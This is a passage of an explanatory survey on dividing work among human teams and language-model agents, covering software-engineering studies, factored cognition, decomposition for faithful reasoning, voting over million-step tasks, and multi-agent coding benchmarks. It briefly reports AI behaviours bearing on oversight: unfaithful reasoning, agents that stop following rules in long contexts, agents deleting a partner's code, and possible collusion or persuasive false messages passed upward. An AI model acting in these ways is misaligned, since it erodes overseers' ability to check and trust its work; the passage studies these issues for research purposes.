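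In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks explained why teams can't let everyone talk to everyone. A team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who might need to communicate, which is 10 pairs for 5 people, 45 for 10, and 1,225 for 50. This is one reason for Brooks's law, that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Another is that existing team members have to spend time training the newcomers.

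Dividing a large team into smaller ones reduces the number of pairs of people who have to communicate. Fifty people in a single team form 1,225 pairs. If they split into ten teams of five, each team has 10 pairs, for a total of 100. If one representative from each team also talks to the other representatives, that adds 45 pairs, bringing the total to 145. But two people in different teams whose parts depend on each other then have to communicate through their representatives or guess.

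Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark's book *Design Rules* (2000) describes how teams can replace much of this communication with design rules, which are decisions made in advance that bind everyone. These include which modules exist, how they connect, and what tests they must pass. Each team can change anything else in its module without asking. In the serialization task, the fixed name, inputs and outputs of the images function would be a design rule.

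Dividing work into modules works best if the module boundaries follow the structure of the problem. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) quotes Baldwin and Clark's definition of a module as a unit whose elements are strongly connected to each other and relatively weakly connected to elements of other units. By this definition, giving five agents separate files doesn't necessarily create five modules, because the files may still depend heavily on each other.

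### How often parallel work conflicts

In *Early Detection of Collaboration Conflicts and Risks*, Brun, Holmes and colleagues (2013) measured how often developers' separate changes fit together, using the histories of nine open-source projects totaling 3.4 million lines of code. About 16% of merges had textual merge conflicts.

Three of the projects had test suites that the researchers could run. For these, Brun and colleagues repeated every merge, tried to build the merged program, and ran its tests:

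| Project | Merges | Textual conflict | Failed build or tests | No conflict found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | 1,362 | 227 (17%) | 55 (4%) | 1,080 (79%) |
| Perl5 | 185 | 14 (8%) | 58 (31%) | 113 (61%) |
| Voldemort | 147 | 25 (17%) | 20 (14%) | 102 (69%) |
| All three | 1,694 | 266 (16%) | 133 (8%) | 1,295 (76%) |

A third of the 399 conflicts were semantic and appeared only as failed builds or tests. Giving each file a single owner would have prevented the textual conflicts, but perhaps few of the semantic ones. The true share of semantic conflicts may be higher, because the tests catch only some of them.

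The rate of textual conflicts alone would also have been a poor guide to which project was safest to divide for parallel work. Perl5 had the lowest rate of textual conflicts among the three projects but the highest rate of conflicts overall, at 39% of merges.

Brun and colleagues measured how long textual conflicts lasted in five projects. The median was 0.7 days and the mean 3.2 days, and one conflict lasted 334 days. In 93% of cases, there was an earlier point when both developers had committed changes that they could still have merged cleanly. Brun and colleagues therefore built a tool, Crystal, that merges and tests developers' work in the background and warns them of conflicts. An orchestrator could do the same for agents that work in separate copies of the code.

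Conflict rates vary between studies. *BDCI* (2017), a paper on detecting conflicts, cites Kasi and Sarma's finding that 34% to 54% of merges in four GitHub projects had conflicts. These figures don't show how much a partition would help, because none comes from comparing the same project with and without one.

### Code ownership and defects

If single ownership improves software, components with one main author should have fewer defects. In *Don't Touch My Code!* (2011), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues tested this on Windows Vista and Windows 7. They studied thousands of binaries (the compiled files that make up Windows) that more than 2,000 developers had worked on. For each binary, they measured the top contributor's share of the changes and counted the minor contributors, who had each made less than 5% of the changes.

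One binary had 8 contributors, 4 of them minor. Another had 78 contributors, 74 of them minor, and had eight times as many failures before release and twice as many after. But the second binary was also larger and had changed more, so the researchers used regression to separate the effect of ownership from those of size, complexity and amount of change.

In the table below, a correlation of 1 means that ranking the binaries by a measure gives the same order as ranking them by failures, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated. The last two rows give the share of the variation in failures that each statistical model explains.

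| | Vista, before release | Vista, after release | Windows 7, before release | Windows 7, after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with number of minor contributors | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.25 |
| Correlation with top contributor's share | −0.49 | −0.49 | −0.29 | −0.02 |
| Explained by size, complexity and amount of change | 26% | 29% | 24% | 18% |
| Explained after adding minor contributors | 46% | 41% | 70% | 21% |

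The results for Windows 7 after release were weak, partly because many binaries had no reported failures at the time of the analysis. In the other three cases, the number of minor contributors explained much more than the top contributor's share, which added at most two percentage points once the model included the other ownership measures. Having few minor contributors therefore seems to matter more than having one dominant author.

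Minor contributors often change a binary because their own work depends on it. For example, a developer fixing media playback in Internet Explorer may have to edit a playback library that someone else owns. Binaries that many other binaries depend on might therefore have both more minor contributors and more failures, even if the minor contributors don't cause the failures. Strict ownership would stop the developer from editing the library, but fixing playback would still require the change.

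Later studies gave mixed results. Gall, Devanbu and colleagues (2010), in *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality*, had found the relationship between ownership and quality in Vista, Eclipse and Firefox, though its strength varied. Foucault, Falleri and Blanc repeated the analysis on seven open-source projects in *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software* and, according to *Code Ownership and Software Quality* (Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka, 2015), found no effect on quality for single files. Greiler and colleagues note that files have far fewer contributors than binaries, so the 5% threshold for a minor contributor may have been too low.

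Greiler and colleagues raised the threshold to 50% and studied Office, Office365, Exchange and Windows. The main contributor's share of a file correlated with the number of bug fixes at −0.25 to −0.48. For directories, the correlation with the average share was stronger, at −0.46 to −0.68. Most of the files flagged by a model that used only ownership measures did have bugs (median precision was 74%), but the model found only 38% of the files with bugs. Much of what makes code defective therefore has little to do with who owns it.

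They also interviewed engineers, mostly from the Office team, which discourages strong ownership. Office engineers work on many files, but an expert in the area approves each change. The engineers worried when the number of contributors to a file surprised them, but not when they had expected several people to edit it. An AI team could use the same arrangement, with several agents allowed to edit a file and one agent reviewing every change to it.

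### Who needs to talk to whom

Cataldo, Herbsleb and colleagues measured whether developers communicate with the people their work depends on, in *Identification of Coordination Requirements* (2006), another paper in Bacchelli's lecture. Their method uses two tables of numbers, or matrices. T records how often each developer changed each file, and D records how often each pair of files changed together. The matrix of coordination requirements is

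R = T D Tᵀ,

where Tᵀ is T with its rows and columns swapped. Developers i and j need to coordinate if the entry Rᵢⱼ is above zero. Congruence is the share of these pairs who actually do coordinate.

Suppose three developers each own one file. File 1 often changes together with file 2, and file 2 with file 3, so developer 2 needs to coordinate with developers 1 and 3. If developers 1 and 2 talk but developers 2 and 3 don't, congruence is 50%. If several developers owned the same file, the formula would also require them to coordinate with each other. A partition removes that requirement but leaves every requirement that comes from dependencies between files.

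In a large software project, Cataldo and colleagues found that development times were shorter when congruence was higher, meaning that developers' actual coordination more closely matched the coordination their work required. The most productive developers changed how they used electronic communication over time and achieved higher congruence. Coordination requirements changed often and frequently crossed team boundaries. If AI projects are similar, an orchestrator that decides at the start which agents may exchange messages will probably leave out some pairs that later need to communicate.

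Communication may also explain why work across several sites can be slow. Herbsleb and Mockus (2003) found that changes involving more than one site took about two and a half times as long as similar changes at a single site. Multi-site changes involved more people, and changes with more people took longer.

Geographic distance between developers doesn't necessarily reduce software quality. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?* (2009), Bird, Nagappan and colleagues compared Windows Vista components built by distributed teams with components built by teams in one place. They found a negligible difference in failures after release, which shrank further when they controlled for the number of developers. *The influence of organizational structure on software quality* used eight measures of organisation, including how far apart a component's developers were in the company's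 structure. These measures identified failure-prone parts of Vista better than measures of the code did.

### Splitting a design too finely

The studies of real teams can't show what would have happened if a project had divided its work differently. Ethiraj and Levinthal simulated this with designs of 30 yes-or-no decisions. The designs have a true structure of five modules, each with six decisions that depend mostly on each other. Each decision contributes a random amount between 0 and 1, which changes if that decision or any decision it depends on changes. The design's score is the average of the 30 contributions.

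The designers don't know the true structure, and divide the decisions equally among 1 to 30 teams. In each period, every team picks one of its decisions at random and reverses it if that would raise its own module's score, assuming nothing else changes. All the teams do this at once, and none considers its effect on the others.

The average score reached 0.680 after 100 periods with five teams, which matched the true structure. A single team reached 0.663, and 30 teams fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Three or six teams did about as well as five, but ten or more did significantly worse.

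A simple example shows why the finest division got stuck. Suppose one team writes a file in the old format while another reads only the new one. Each would do better by matching the other, so both switch formats at the same time, and the formats still don't match. In the next period, both switch back. Ethiraj and Levinthal got similar results when only one module could change at a time, because a change that improves one module can make another worse.

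Having too few teams slowed improvement. A single team makes only one change per period, so it was far behind five teams after 25 periods. But it kept improving and reached 0.685 after 1,000 periods, slightly above the level where five teams had stopped. In this model, dividing the work correctly saves time, but dividing it too finely prevents the design from ever becoming good. Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure of the structure should prefer too few modules to too many.

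They also let ten firms work on the same design and copy each other's better modules. When firms improved only by copying, splitting too finely did less harm than splitting too coarsely. When their teams also kept changing their own modules, five modules again did best, at 0.718, and designs with 15 or 30 barely improved. An orchestrator could do something similar by having several teams attempt the same task and combining the best parts of their work. This would probably be much cheaper with AI agents than with human engineers, but the simulation suggests that it works poorly if the parts are very small and keep changing.

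Ethiraj and Levinthal describe the design of Intel's Itanium chip, which as many as 500 people worked on. Separate groups designed the modules without knowing exactly how they would fit together. When the team first assembled them in 1996, the chip was too big to manufacture economically, and the modules kept growing as the groups refined them. Each group had its own module, but all the modules shared the same limited area of silicon. A new manufacturing process solved the size problem. The engineers then sped up slow signals in some modules, which disrupted the timing in others and forced several hundred people to revise their work.

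### How well the findings carry over to AI agents

The studies of ownership, congruence and mirroring are correlational, so a designer can't assume that changing who owns what would produce the same differences. Parnas's example and Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation avoid this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the division. But Parnas used one small program, and the simulated teams can't read each other's work or predict its effects. AI agents often can, and doing so might help them avoid some of the endless switching.

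Human teams also communicate informally. A developer can ask a colleague in another team about a function or hear over lunch that it is about to change. Developers in the ownership studies could do this, so strict ownership may work less well for agents with isolated contexts. The congruence study suggests why, since its most productive developers succeeded partly by adapting their communication as the work changed.

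Some of the things that slow human teams may slow AI agents less. Brooks's formula gives the same number of pairs for a team of agents as for a human team of the same size, but agents can exchange messages quickly and don't need to meet. They may also need less training before they can start, though each one still has to read enough of the project to do its part.

The benefit of ownership may also depend on experience. A developer who has written most of a component usually knows it well. An agent that has just started and has read only part of a file may know no more about that file than a minor contributor would, even if the orchestrator calls the agent its owner. Long-running agents, or agents with good notes from earlier work, may gain more from ownership.

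These studies measured defects, delays and failed merges, which affect whether the joint task succeeds. The developers had no evident reason to sabotage each other, so the results are weak evidence about whether separate subgoals would stop AI agents from fighting. The merge conflicts that Brun and colleagues counted mostly came from poor coordination between people who wanted the same program to work. Merge conflicts also occur among AI-written changes.

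## Experiments on splitting reasoning into small isolated steps

The developers in those studies knew what program they were building and could ask each other about it. Factored cognition assumes neither. It is the idea that many workers, whether people or AI models, can solve a hard problem together when each sees only one small, mostly self-contained question and may not know what the larger problem is.

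The research organisation Ought tested this idea, and its project description, *Factored Cognition*, explains it with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can hand tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, who also have 15 minutes each. Together they can put in about 25 hours of thought. If every copy has 100 assistants of its own, the total passes 2,500 hours, although nobody works for more than 15 minutes. It isn't obvious what such a group could achieve. Some physics questions take years of study to understand and may not break into pieces that a newcomer can handle in 15 minutes.

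### Why small steps looked safer

Factored cognition is central to Iterated Distillation and Amplification, Paul Christiano's plan for making AI systems more capable while keeping them aligned with what people want. A developer first trains a model to imitate how a person handles a short task. The task has to be short because a developer can record thousands of people working for ten minutes but not for ten years. Many copies of the model then work together on a larger question (amplification), and the developer trains a new model to imitate the group's answers (distillation). Repeating these two steps should produce a more capable model each time.

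The plan's supporters hope that small steps will make the system easier to oversee. The workers pass each other messages in plain language, so a person can read any question and check its answer. A worker that only answers the question it is given also has little opportunity to pursue a plan of its own. But a person who approves every step could still miss a danger that comes from combining them, as when two agents each hold one ingredient of a forbidden capability.

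Factored cognition separates what workers know but doesn't give them separate goals. They are all supposed to seek a correct answer to the original question, and none gains by blocking another. Several workers may also answer the same question so that someone can compare their answers. Experiments on factored cognition therefore reveal little about conflict between workers.

### Programming in ten-minute turns

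Ought tested the idea with a relay in which human programmers took turns at mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler. One of the simpler puzzles is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes and a code editor. After ten minutes, a new player who had seen none of the earlier work took over the notes and the code. The relay ended when someone computed the correct answer, which the website could confirm.

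Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles, worked on them for 48 hours in total, and solved four. The organisers thought one player alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle, so 48 hours would have been enough for at least 32.

That comparison is too harsh on the relays. Fifteen of the 40 puzzles had five players or fewer, so those relays stopped after at most 50 minutes. Nobody timed people working alone on the same puzzles, and the relay players had little practice at dividing problems. The organisers concluded only that relays with inexperienced players are probably less efficient than one person working alone.

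The individual relays are more informative than the overall rate. On one puzzle, players built on each other's work and solved it after three attempts. On another, 41 players made substantial progress but never found a mistake in a single line of code, because ten minutes was too short to understand a program of that size. One participant recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same participant made the most progress when an earlier player had left a job that didn't require understanding the rest of the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

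According to a second-hand account, one player sometimes ignored the notes and solved the whole puzzle in a single turn. Such a solution counts as a success for the relay but isn't evidence for factored cognition.

The failures were also weaker evidence against the idea than they might seem, because at least one researcher who was hopeful about it had predicted them. Before any relay took place, the researcher guessed that one of the harder puzzles would take over 1,500 turns, more than 50 times as long as one person would need, and that a player might well ignore the earlier work. The relays also differed from the thought experiment in structure, since they formed a chain in which each player inherited all the earlier work, rather than a tree in which each worker sees one branch. Ought later built software for dividing questions into trees of this kind.

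### Isolated answers and faithful reasoning

People can oversee a model by reading its reasoning only if that reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model actually reached its answer. Language models often write plausible steps that had little to do with the answer. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether isolating the steps would make the reasoning more faithful.

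One experiment compared three ways of getting a model to reason before answering a multiple-choice question. In chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning as continuous text. In chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes and answers smaller questions, all in one context. In factored decomposition, it also writes smaller questions, but answers each in a fresh context that contains neither the original question nor the other smaller questions and their answers, unless the smaller question itself includes an earlier answer. The model then reads all the answers and chooses one of the multiple-choice options.

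One example question is whether the cartoon dog Scooby Doo could fit in a kangaroo's pouch. Factored decomposition splits this into separate questions about what kind of dog he is, how big that breed grows and how big a pouch is. If the user has hinted that the answer is yes, the copy of the model that estimates the pouch's size does not receive the hint.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues used 1,200 questions from four sets and a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3:

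| | Chain of thought | Decomposition in one context | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Sensitivity to mistakes added to the reasoning | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Change in accuracy with a misleading hint (points) | −11.3 | −16.0 | −3.6 |

Higher sensitivity suggests that the model uses the reasoning it has written. The middle column helps separate the effect of asking smaller questions from the effect of isolation. Writing smaller questions in one context accounts for about four fifths of the gain in sensitivity to mistakes, but with misleading hints the model did worse this way than under chain of thought. Only isolation reduced the effect of the hints, and it lowered accuracy by about four points.

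A model that relies on its written steps is easier to check, but an error in one step is more likely to reach the final answer. These figures come from a 2023 model, so they are better evidence for the mechanism (a worker can't be influenced by something it hasn't seen) than for the size of the effect in current models.

### Arguments over whether hard problems divide

Radhakrishnan and colleagues chose two of their four question sets because the questions were well suited to step-by-step reasoning. Critics of factored cognition doubt that the most important problems are. They accept that assembly lines and competitive markets divide enormous jobs among people who know little about the whole, but say this proves only that some problems can be divided. A safety plan built on dividing everything fails if any subproblem, at any level, can't be divided.

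The critics' argument gets stronger as the number of subproblems grows. If a plan requires 100 subproblems to divide, and each has an independent 99% chance of dividing, the chance that all of them do is 37%. With 500 subproblems, the chance is less than 1%.

However, a subproblem that can't be divided may still be solvable. A designer can give all of it to one worker with more time, and the rest of the plan can continue, but the designer can no longer check that part in small steps. The argument therefore depends on how large the biggest indivisible piece is compared with what one trusted worker can solve and one person can review. That piece may be small for a web server but nearly the whole problem for a new scientific theory.

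Some defenders of factored cognition point to large companies, which would hardly hire hundreds of people if dividing the work didn't pay. Critics reply that a hundred people can do more in a month than one because they work a hundred times the hours. Factored cognition is the stronger claim that nobody in the group needs to do more than a small, simple task, whereas employees of a successful company may spend years learning how their work fits with everyone else's. One engineer with experience of such teams recalled that the best fix for a laser problem was sometimes to change the software, which nobody would have noticed if the laser specialist had known only about lasers.

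The critics also compare factored cognition to a bureaucracy. Most people in bureaucracies are honestly trying to help, they argue, and the results are still often poor, because good interfaces between jobs are hard to find. Defenders answer that a group of AI copies would differ from a bureaucracy in useful ways:

- Copies of one model would have the same goal, so they would have less reason to play politics.
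- A designer could work out an elaborate procedure once and give it to every copy, whereas an organisation has to train each employee.
- A group of copies could grow far beyond any human organisation. If each agent can ask two questions, 100 rounds of amplification imitate a group of about 2¹⁰⁰ agents.

The second reply seems the strongest, and at least one critic accepted it but noted that hardly anyone had tested such procedures. The third reply assumes that the group gets better as it grows, which is the point in dispute.

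The first reply matters most for separate subgoals, because it treats conflict as the main cause of failure. Economic theory gives this view some support, since most economic explanations for waste within and between firms assume that people have different interests. But people who trust each other also coordinate badly. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the residents of one shared house spent hours every week negotiating what each could do. They then agreed that anyone could do anything, but would pay the house one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of catching the virus. They already trusted each other to be honest about the risks, and the charge helped because each person could see from it what an outing cost the others. Workers with identical goals would still need this kind of information, and isolation makes it harder to get.

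### Knowledge that arrives too late

Another objection to factored cognition is that a worker answers its question and leaves, so it can't speak up when its knowledge becomes relevant later. In a meeting, someone who has been silent may hear a colleague suggest an idea and say, without being asked, that they tried it last week and it failed.

For example, one worker might report that Python programs run the same way on Windows and on a Mac. That is a reasonable answer, though there are exceptions, such as how each system writes file locations. A later worker writing code that opens files would need to know about this exception, but neither worker knows that the other's work involves it. The person in charge could ask the first worker again, but would first have to realise that there was something to ask.

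The relay's faulty line of code shows the same difficulty. Whoever wrote it might have recognised the wrong results at once, but would have needed another turn at the right moment. The workers who read conflicting revenue figures in separate documents were in a similar position. Defenders concede the point but reply that a known problem may have a solution. A designer could keep every worker's notes and have another agent search them for anything relevant to the current step. That agent would need to see a large part of the problem, so the design would be less isolated.

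Isolation can also let bad answers spread. Suppose a worker deep in the tree ignores its question and returns an alarming message for the person at the top. If the message is persuasive, each worker may pass it upwards, whether or not it is true. With enough workers, the messages that reach the top might be the most persuasive ones, even though nobody meant to deceive. Defenders of the approach suggest spending most of the group's effort on checking, with parallel teams that criticise each other. One defender puts the share at over 99%, which means at least 100 times as much work as the answer itself required. That much extra work might be acceptable in a safety plan, but developers in a hurry probably wouldn't do it.

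### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the best result so far for dividing a task into extremely small steps. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

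Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a new agent. The agent received a strategy for the puzzle, the current positions of the disks and the previous move, but not the moves before that. It returned the next move and the new positions, which went to the next agent.

Even a very reliable agent would fail over so many steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, it has about a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps and practically none of getting through a million. The system therefore asked for several independent answers at every step and stopped when one answer was k votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability p, and all wrong agents give the same wrong answer, the vote picks the right one with probability

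pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

For a task of L steps, the chance of no errors at all is

(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ᴸ.

A small increase in k makes an enormous difference. For the 20-disk puzzle, the formula gives:

| Error rate of one agent | Lead required (k) | Chance of no errors | Chance with a lead one vote smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 99.9% | 35% |
| 1% | 4 | 98.9% | 34% |
| 10% | 8 | 97.6% | 80% |

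The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer needs only a few more votes per step. Voting works much less well when each agent does a long piece of work, because two agents rarely make exactly the same series of choices. With an error rate of 1% and the same lead, the whole task would cost about 2.7 times as much if each agent made 100 moves instead of one, and about 23,000 times as much if each made 1,000.

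The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini, a small, cheap model, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. They threw away answers that were too long or in the wrong format. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

Throwing away suspicious answers mattered because the formula assumes agents make mistakes independently. In a trial of 10,000 steps run twice, no step went wrong both times. But in the full run, a few steps were much harder than the rest for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) gives a simple model of shared errors. If each agent errs 1% of the time, but one time in ten all the agents copy a single answer, the vote is wrong at least 0.1% of the time, however many agents take part. The system then has at most a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps.

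The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. The positions of 20 disks fit in a short message and contain everything the next agent needs. Each step has one correct answer, which makes votes easy to compare. The steps are also about equally hard, and the prompt gave a strategy that already divided the problem. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested agents' ability to carry out a plan but not the insight needed to make one. In a preliminary experiment on multiplying large numbers, agents also proposed ways to divide the problem and voted on them, and the researchers call the results promising.

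These conditions address part of the critics' argument. The experiment shows that unreliable workers can solve a problem very reliably once someone has found a good way to divide it, but not that most hard problems can be divided well.

Meyerson and colleagues also suggest that tiny steps could make AI safer, because an agent that sees and controls almost nothing is easier to audit, and independent agents on each step would find it harder to collude. Both suggestions are plausible, but the experiment did not test them, because moving disks gave the agents no reason to collude and nothing harmful to do. The system also did not divide the work into non-overlapping subgoals, since at least three agents worked on every step. Assigning exactly one agent to each subgoal would remove the voting, which provided the error correction that made the result possible.

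### When a fresh agent is worth the handoff

In most tasks, a worker can't pass on everything important in a few lines. Anchan and Sen model the choice between continuing with one agent and handing off to a series of fresh ones. A single agent tends to make more mistakes as its context grows with every step, which they call the attention tax. A fresh agent starts with a short context, but the summary it receives may leave something out, which they call the handoff tax.

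They measure both taxes as losses in the logarithm of the success probability, so that losses from different steps add up. A loss of 0.02, for instance, lowers the chance of success by about 2%. Let each step add n tokens (short pieces of text) to the context, let each token raise the loss at every later step by λ, and let a handoff cost h and use a summary of s tokens. If every agent takes one step, fresh agents do better once the number of steps L satisfies

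L > 2(h + λs)/(λn).

In the worked example, an agent checks a ledger of financial transactions, with n = 400, s = 300, λ = 0.000005 and h = 0.02. The right-hand side is 21.5, so fresh agents do better when the ledger has at least 22 transactions. Raising h to 0.05 raises this threshold to 52. Handing over after every transaction is also wasteful. For long ledgers, the best number of transactions per agent is about √(2h/(λn)), which is 4.5 in the example.

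If a longer context doesn't lead to more mistakes, λ is 0 and a single agent is always at least as good as several agents, because each handoff can only lose information. Anchan and Sen use this to explain why some papers prove that one agent is better and others find large gains from dividing the work.

They then tested the model on computer-generated ledgers with gpt-oss-20b, a small open language model. Some transactions cancelled an earlier one and identified it only by number, so the agent needed the amount from 3 to 12 steps earlier. The single agent handled the whole ledger in one conversation. In the divided system, a new agent took over after every five transactions and started from a note of about 300 tokens. The single agent got 2.7% of steps wrong when its context was below 2,000 tokens, and 71% when above 36,000.

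The model used separate measurements of the two taxes to estimate the crossover at 10 transactions, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 27. Anchan and Sen ran both systems on 100 ledgers of each length. The first four columns of results count a ledger as a success if every step except percentage fees was right and every note carried the balance forward. The last two columns require the exact final balance.

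| Transactions | Predicted: one agent | Predicted: divided | Observed: one agent | Observed: divided | Exact balance: one agent | Exact balance: divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 61% | 50% | 69% | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 1% | 27% | 6% | 24% | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 7% | 0% | 11% | 0% | 10% |

The divided system did better at every length, as the model predicted. But the crossover was only calculated, because even the shortest ledgers, at 20 transactions, were too long to show it. The handoff tax was also very uncertain, at an estimated 0.036 per handoff with a range from −0.10 to 0.18, so the data can't rule out that the notes did no harm. Anchan and Sen settled the details of their analysis after the runs were complete, which makes the close match between prediction and result somewhat less impressive.

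The divided system still failed on 90% of the longest ledgers. With a loss of 0.036 at each handoff, the 19 handoffs in a 100-transaction ledger would halve the chance of success, even if the agents made no other mistakes. At that rate, a system would have almost no chance of completing a million handoffs. To have a fair chance, it could lose only about one part in a million at each one. Handoffs in the disk puzzle could be that reliable, but written summaries rarely will be.

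An earlier trial by Anchan and Sen bears more directly on safety. They gave the same model an instruction to put its answer in a particular form, followed by up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text and then arithmetic problems. The extra text barely affected the arithmetic, but the share of responses that didn't follow the instruction rose from 0% to 25.5%, and most of those still had the correct number. If long contexts affect safety rules in the same way, a long-running agent could remain competent while it stopped following them. Fresh agents might avoid this if the designer puts the rules in every agent's prompt instead of relying on the previous agent to include them in its note.

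## Benchmarks of language-model agents that divide a task

The experiments on small steps mostly used puzzles, ledgers and exam-style questions. Several benchmarks test teams of language-model agents on work closer to what people use them for, such as adding features to a program or researching a company. These benchmarks compare a team with a single agent and score whether the finished work is correct. The agents in a team all serve one user and gain nothing from each other's failure. The scores are therefore direct evidence about whether dividing a task helps to complete it, but very weak evidence about whether it stops agents from working against each other.

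### Two features in one codebase

The two agents working on image serialization were attempting one of 652 tasks in CooperBench. Khatua and colleagues built the tasks from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The features are small, changing 52 lines on average, but many of the pairs touch the same code. In 77% of tasks, the reference solutions for the two features conflict. The table shows how often single agents and pairs got both features to pass their tests:

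| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% | 38% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% | 27% |

The loss doesn't track coding ability, since MiniMax-M2 was the third-best model alone but lost the most in pairs. The gap between single agents and pairs was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents can spare effort for coordination when the coding is easy but not when it is harder. The gap was smaller on the hardest tasks because single agents rarely succeeded either.

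On 46 of the tasks, success fell as teams grew, from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each new agent added a feature, some of this decline would happen even without coordination problems, because every feature has to pass. If each feature passed independently 83% of the time, two would both pass 69% of the time and four would all pass 47% of the time. The observed 30% is well below 47%, though 46 tasks is a small sample.

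### Fewer merge conflicts but no more successes

Khatua and colleagues ran every model with and without the messaging tool. Agents with the tool spent up to 20% of their actions on messages. Messaging significantly reduced merge conflicts for most models, but it did not significantly change any model's success rate.

The way the benchmark merges code explains part of this result. It first tries an ordinary merge. If the merged program fails, it tries keeping both agents' lines wherever they clash. As a last resort, a small model trained for the purpose tidies up trivial conflicts, such as differences in indentation. GPT-5's success rate after each stage was:

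| After this stage | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary merge | 13.9% | 20.4% |
| Keeping both agents' lines | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Small model tidies up | 27.9% | 27.9% |

Talking prevented many conflicts, but mostly ones that the later stages could have repaired anyway. The failures that remained had other causes.

The prompt in these runs already included instructions for the agents to divide files into non-overlapping sections and give each other exact line numbers. In one successful pair, the first agent claimed lines 68 to 84 of a file, and the second promised to leave those lines alone and insert its own function from line 85. Other successful pairs confirmed who would write which part, or chose between two fully specified plans before starting.

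Line-level boundaries prevent only merge conflicts, though Khatua and colleagues argue that they make conflict impossible. In one case, two agents were changing a function that loads images. One was adding a correction for photographs stored sideways, the other was adding a crop, and they agreed that the correction would come first. Their changes merged without conflicts, but the correction was missing from the merged function.

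The examples also don't show how much a careful split helps, because Khatua and colleagues picked them from successful runs. They call the behaviour unprompted, but the prompt included a request for line ranges in both successful and failed runs.

GPT-5 sorted the failed runs by their main symptom. Human experts agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 cases.

| Symptom | Share of coordination failures |
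|---|---|
| Work overlap: both agents write the same functionality | 33.2% |
| Divergent architecture: the agents make incompatible design decisions | 29.7% |
| Repetitive messages | 14.7% |
| Unanswered questions or requests | 8.7% |
| Six rarer symptoms, such as broken promises | 13.6% |

An enforced partition should prevent much of the work overlap. In one case, an agent warned its partner not to add code that the agent was already writing. The partner added it anyway, and its faulty version ended up in the merged program. Preventing overlap would do less to prevent divergent architecture. In one such failure, an agent rewrote a class (a unit of code) and deleted functions that its partner had added beside it. The merge reported no conflicts, but the program crashed when it tried to import the missing functions.

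None of these labels records intent, so an agent that destroyed its partner's code on purpose could get the same label as one that did so carelessly. The messages suggest carelessness in this case, because the agent that rewrote the class had predicted that the two sets of changes would combine cleanly.

Khatua and colleagues also read 50 failed runs themselves to look for underlying causes. In 42% of them, an agent had heard what its partner was doing but still acted as if the partner's work didn't exist. In 32%, an agent didn't do what it had promised, and in the other 26%, the agents failed to exchange the information they needed. More communication would help in only some of these cases. Khatua and colleagues recommend commitments that a partner can check, such as pasting the exact name and inputs of a new function into a message.

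### Putting one agent in charge of the merge

In the original pairs, neither agent was responsible for recombination. The project that maintains the benchmark, CooperBench (2026), has since tested a team with a lead. Each agent still writes one feature, but the lead then adds the other agent's code to its own and reruns the tests. The agents also share a task list and notes. The scores, published in May, are for the newer model GPT-5.5:

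| Arrangement | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, both features | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents sharing a code repository | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Lead and member | 61% | 4 min 23 s |

The arrangement with a lead was the slowest because the lead worked for about two minutes after the other agent had finished. Its agents' changes conflicted in 79% of tasks, compared with 56% for the pairs without a lead, yet it succeeded more often. Having an agent to resolve conflicts seems to have mattered more than avoiding them. When the lead's team failed, the cause was usually a combined program that wouldn't run, rather than a mistake in either feature.

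Sharing a repository also created a new problem. Although their assignments didn't overlap, the agents in 32% of the pairs without a lead gradually abandoned the division, copying each other's work until they had identical code and often losing one of the features.

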